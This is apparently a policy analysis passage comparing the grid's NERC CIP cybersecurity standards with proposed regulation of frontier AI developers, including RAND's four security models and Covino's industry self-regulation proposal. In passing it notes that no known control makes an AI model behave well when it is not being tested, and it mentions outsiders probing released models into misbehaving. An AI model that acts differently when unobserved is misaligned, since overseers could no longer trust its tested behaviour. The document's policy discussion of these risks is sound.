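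But the attack is also poor evidence that the required controls fail. Weiss quotes the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) as saying that every victim infected in the wider malware campaign had connected its control system directly to the internet without proper protection. Those victims lacked the sort of basic barrier that CIP-005 requires, which is an argument for extending the standards to more equipment.

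In another of Weiss's examples, an organisation followed its procedures and still caused a failure. Its staff installed a routine firewall patch and lost communications with other organisations' control centres for more than 30 minutes. The equipment was in a category that did not require formal advance notice to everyone affected, so the security team told them just before the change. According to an internal investigation, the late warning probably made the failure worse. The standards allowed earlier notice, but the staff seem to have treated the minimum as sufficient, which is what critics mean when they say that compliance displaces judgement.

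The clearest evidence of harm comes from the early years. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure*, report that plant managers were avoiding the cost of compliance by removing their plants' ability to restart the grid after a total blackout. The practice was revealed at an industry conference in 2008. A grid with fewer plants that can restart it takes longer to recover from any blackout, including one caused by a storm. Anderson and Fuloria don't say how many plants did this, so nobody can weigh the harm against the benefits of the controls.

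The evidence that the standards set a minimum level of security is stronger than the evidence that they made the grid less safe overall. Stronger login checks and protected networks address methods that attackers have used. The displacement argument depends on what utilities would otherwise have done with the money, which probably varied widely. It is most persuasive for large, careful utilities and least persuasive for those that had done almost nothing about security.

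### Why the question is hard to settle

In July 2018, DHS reported that Russian agents had penetrated the control rooms of American utilities. In *Should the Government Require Companies to Meet Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Infrastructure?* (Forno and Hobson, 2018), Richard Forno responded to such threats by calling for government standards, random inspections and serious penalties, while Anne Hobson thought compliance could give managers a "false sense of security" and draw money away from newer, more resilient systems. DHS later said that the one control system the intruders reached belonged to a very small generator. The July report therefore gave little evidence of how well the standards protected the large control centres to which they mainly apply.

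Successful attacks are so rare that even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the standards work. Suppose that without the standards, hackers would black out part of the grid once every 20 years on average. The chance of 18 years without such a blackout would be about 64% if the standards halved that rate, and about 41% if they had no effect.

Smaller break-ins happen more often, but outsiders can't count them reliably because utilities interpret the reporting rules differently and NERC keeps the details of violations confidential. Companies also have trouble measuring the risk themselves. Joel Brenner reports that participants from every sector at MIT workshops in 2015 and 2016 complained that network risk was hard to quantify. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' security to determine which of the American regimes they studied works best.

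A comparison group would help, and Anderson and Fuloria thought one was forming. The United States was regulating the cybersecurity of electricity but not of oil and gas, while Britain was relying on industry's own efforts. However, oil companies already had stronger risk management, because an explosion can kill people and cost billions. The comparison with Britain ended in 2018, when Britain introduced its own rules. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline hit a company with no mandatory cybersecurity rules, but the ransomware infected its business computers, which the CIP standards mostly don't cover at utilities either.

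*An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) makes the broadest comparison of industries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. It found that cybersecurity policy worked better in some sectors than in others, and that the main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to companies' own operations and the regulatory pressure on them. This further supports the view that compulsion helps. But the study is qualitative, and it measures how well public policy performed rather than whether the rate of break-ins fell.

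Regulators could learn more by comparing plants just above and just below their own thresholds. A power plant just above 1,500 MW normally has to meet the medium-impact requirements, while one just below has to meet far fewer. If the same team tried to break into a random sample of both, the difference in how often it succeeded would suggest what the extra requirements achieve. Owners who split up their control systems to get a low rating would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than another opinion survey.

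### How AI differs from the grid

NERC oversees many hundreds of companies, whereas the frontier AI laws cover a handful. In an industry of 1,000 companies, an agency with 20 technical staff would have one person for every 50 companies and would have to rely on standard forms and samples. With ten AI developers, it could assign two people to each, and they could study raw test results and question the engineers. Having so few companies makes checkbox compliance easier to prevent, but it also gives the developers more chance to win over the few officials who understand their work, and it leaves researchers with too few companies for a statistical study of whether the law is working.

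The advantage doesn't extend to AI rules for everyday uses such as hiring. Those rules may apply to thousands of businesses with little in common, so regulators will probably rely on documents even more than NERC does.

Costs make decay more likely for AI frameworks, because a regulated utility can often recover reasonable security spending from its customers, while an AI company has to earn the money in a competitive market. A company may abandon a duty that costs more than it brings in, as the plants that gave up their ability to restart the grid did. PJM, which runs the grid across several eastern states, considered letting such plants recover their compliance costs. AI developers have no comparable arrangement, though the largest can raise enormous sums from investors. Developers also have more reason than a utility to keep paperwork cheap, which is useful as long as they cut forms rather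 than tests.

The lack of settled methods probably has a stronger effect in the same direction. Security engineers broadly agree that a second login check stops many attackers who have stolen a password, so a utility that installs one only to please an auditor is still safer. Nobody has an equally reliable control that makes an AI model behave well when it isn't being tested, so a developer can carry out every safety procedure in its framework and get much less protection than the utility does.

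Companies have not agreed on a standard even for the security of AI models, where the methods are more mature. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on at least six different standards and guides. If lawmakers borrow an existing list of controls, it may not suit the systems it covers. Jablonski and colleagues examined 292 American policy documents and found 46 provisions about keeping physical systems running during a cyberattack. Of these, 28 relied on general office-computing standards, which require measures such as logs and passwords but no analysis of physical hazards. Such measures can themselves be dangerous. In one case, a lockout designed to stop password guessing kept operators out of a building's controls in an emergency.

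Jablonski and colleagues coded the documents themselves, and their collection leans towards defence, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also studied what the rules require, not what companies do. But borrowing controls from another field is a real danger for AI, because a company can easily have a well-run management system and a model that nobody knows how to control.

Competition is another reason to expect decay. A utility with a local monopoly on power lines loses few customers if it spends an extra month on a safety check, but an AI developer that does the same may lose customers to a rival's new model. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading laboratories who said the laboratories were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. The threat to a company's own operations, which Atkins and Lawson found so important, is also weaker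 for some AI risks. A blackout stops a utility from selling electricity, but a model that helps a stranger build a weapon may not interrupt its developer's business.

Competition also makes a common rule more valuable, because a developer doesn't fall behind its rivals by running a test they all have to run. This works only if companies trust the regulator to catch those that skip the test, and if the rule covers enough of their rivals, including foreign ones.

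Public attention works against decay, and AI companies' safety frameworks get more of it than the grid's CIP standards do. Few people outside the power industry follow the CIP standards, and customers can't test a substation. Journalists and researchers read the AI frameworks closely, and anyone can try to make a released model misbehave. If a company claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, someone may post proof to the contrary within hours. Outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally, and attention may also encourage companies to polish the documents that people read. Still, public testing produces evidence that the companies don't control, and there is little such evidence about the grid.

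### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to make AI developers protect their systems against threats such as theft and sabotage. Their ratings below are judgements, not measurements. They interviewed 17 people for the study, few of whom worked at AI laboratories.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High-risk developers register, submit security plans and undergo inspections and government break-in tests | High | High | High |
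| Authorisation for federal use | Developers pass an outside assessment before federal agencies use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, outside auditors check members and a public register lists those that pass | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | The government helps willing companies with standards, intelligence, break-in tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

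The compulsory model would need a new law and a new institute in the Department of Commerce that could fine developers or suspend their operations. Its greatest weakness is that it depends on the government staying competent and interested for decades. An independent review found that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially. If an AI institute's guidance were ten years old, companies would have to spend their time on threats that no longer mattered.

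Authorisation for federal use would apply only to companies that want government business, so others could stay outside it. If the government made the requirements strict enough to stop foreign spies, more developers might decide that its contracts weren't worth the trouble. Delays are also a risk, since the existing federal programme for approving cloud services became so slow that some agencies used services it had not certified.

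A certification scheme run by an industry consortium would give developers a stake in the rules and draw on their expertise. But the consortium would have to keep its standards easy enough that companies would join voluntarily. Evaluations of the payment-card industry's scheme, which is of this type, also found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

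Voluntary cooperation could begin soonest and would cost companies the least. A careless developer could decline the help, but a careful one would benefit, particularly from government warnings about foreign spies that it could not get elsewhere.

### Copying NERC for AI

In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Christopher Covino proposed regulating AI developers much as Congress regulates the grid. An industry body would write and enforce the standards, and a government agency would approve them and request new ones. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could grow into this body. He thought traditional regulation had little chance in Congress, and pointed to Republican and industry support for a similar body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities.

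Covino's main complaint was that American policy put too much responsibility on businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and too little on the developers. He compared this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. The comparison is good because a hospital can't fix a flaw in a model it didn't build. That is a reason to regulate developers, but it doesn't show that they should write the rules.

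He conceded that critics would worry about self-policing, regulatory capture and lax standards, that AI developers would prefer to keep things as they were, and that the grid's system had taken decades to develop. Mitch and colleagues give some support to the worry about lax standards, citing a review that found the grid's industry-written rules did not fully cover the best practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

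The most serious objection is that AI companies have less reason than utilities to police one another. Mitch and colleagues found that industries took the lead where companies depended on each other, as in electricity and card payments. The government usually took charge where the main danger was a catastrophe for the public, as with nuclear plants and hazardous chemicals. AI companies depend on each other less than utilities do, since a company may suffer no direct harm if thieves steal a rival's model.

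An AI body would also have far fewer members than NERC. NERC's ballots balance the interests of transmission owners, generators, electricity users and others, but a vote among five AI developers would include only competitors with similar interests. Covino wanted strong government oversight and a say for civil society. To give outside groups real influence over the standards, Congress could let business customers, insurers and independent researchers vote. It could also let the overseeing agency write a standard itself when the industry's draft was too weak, which FERC cannot do for the grid.
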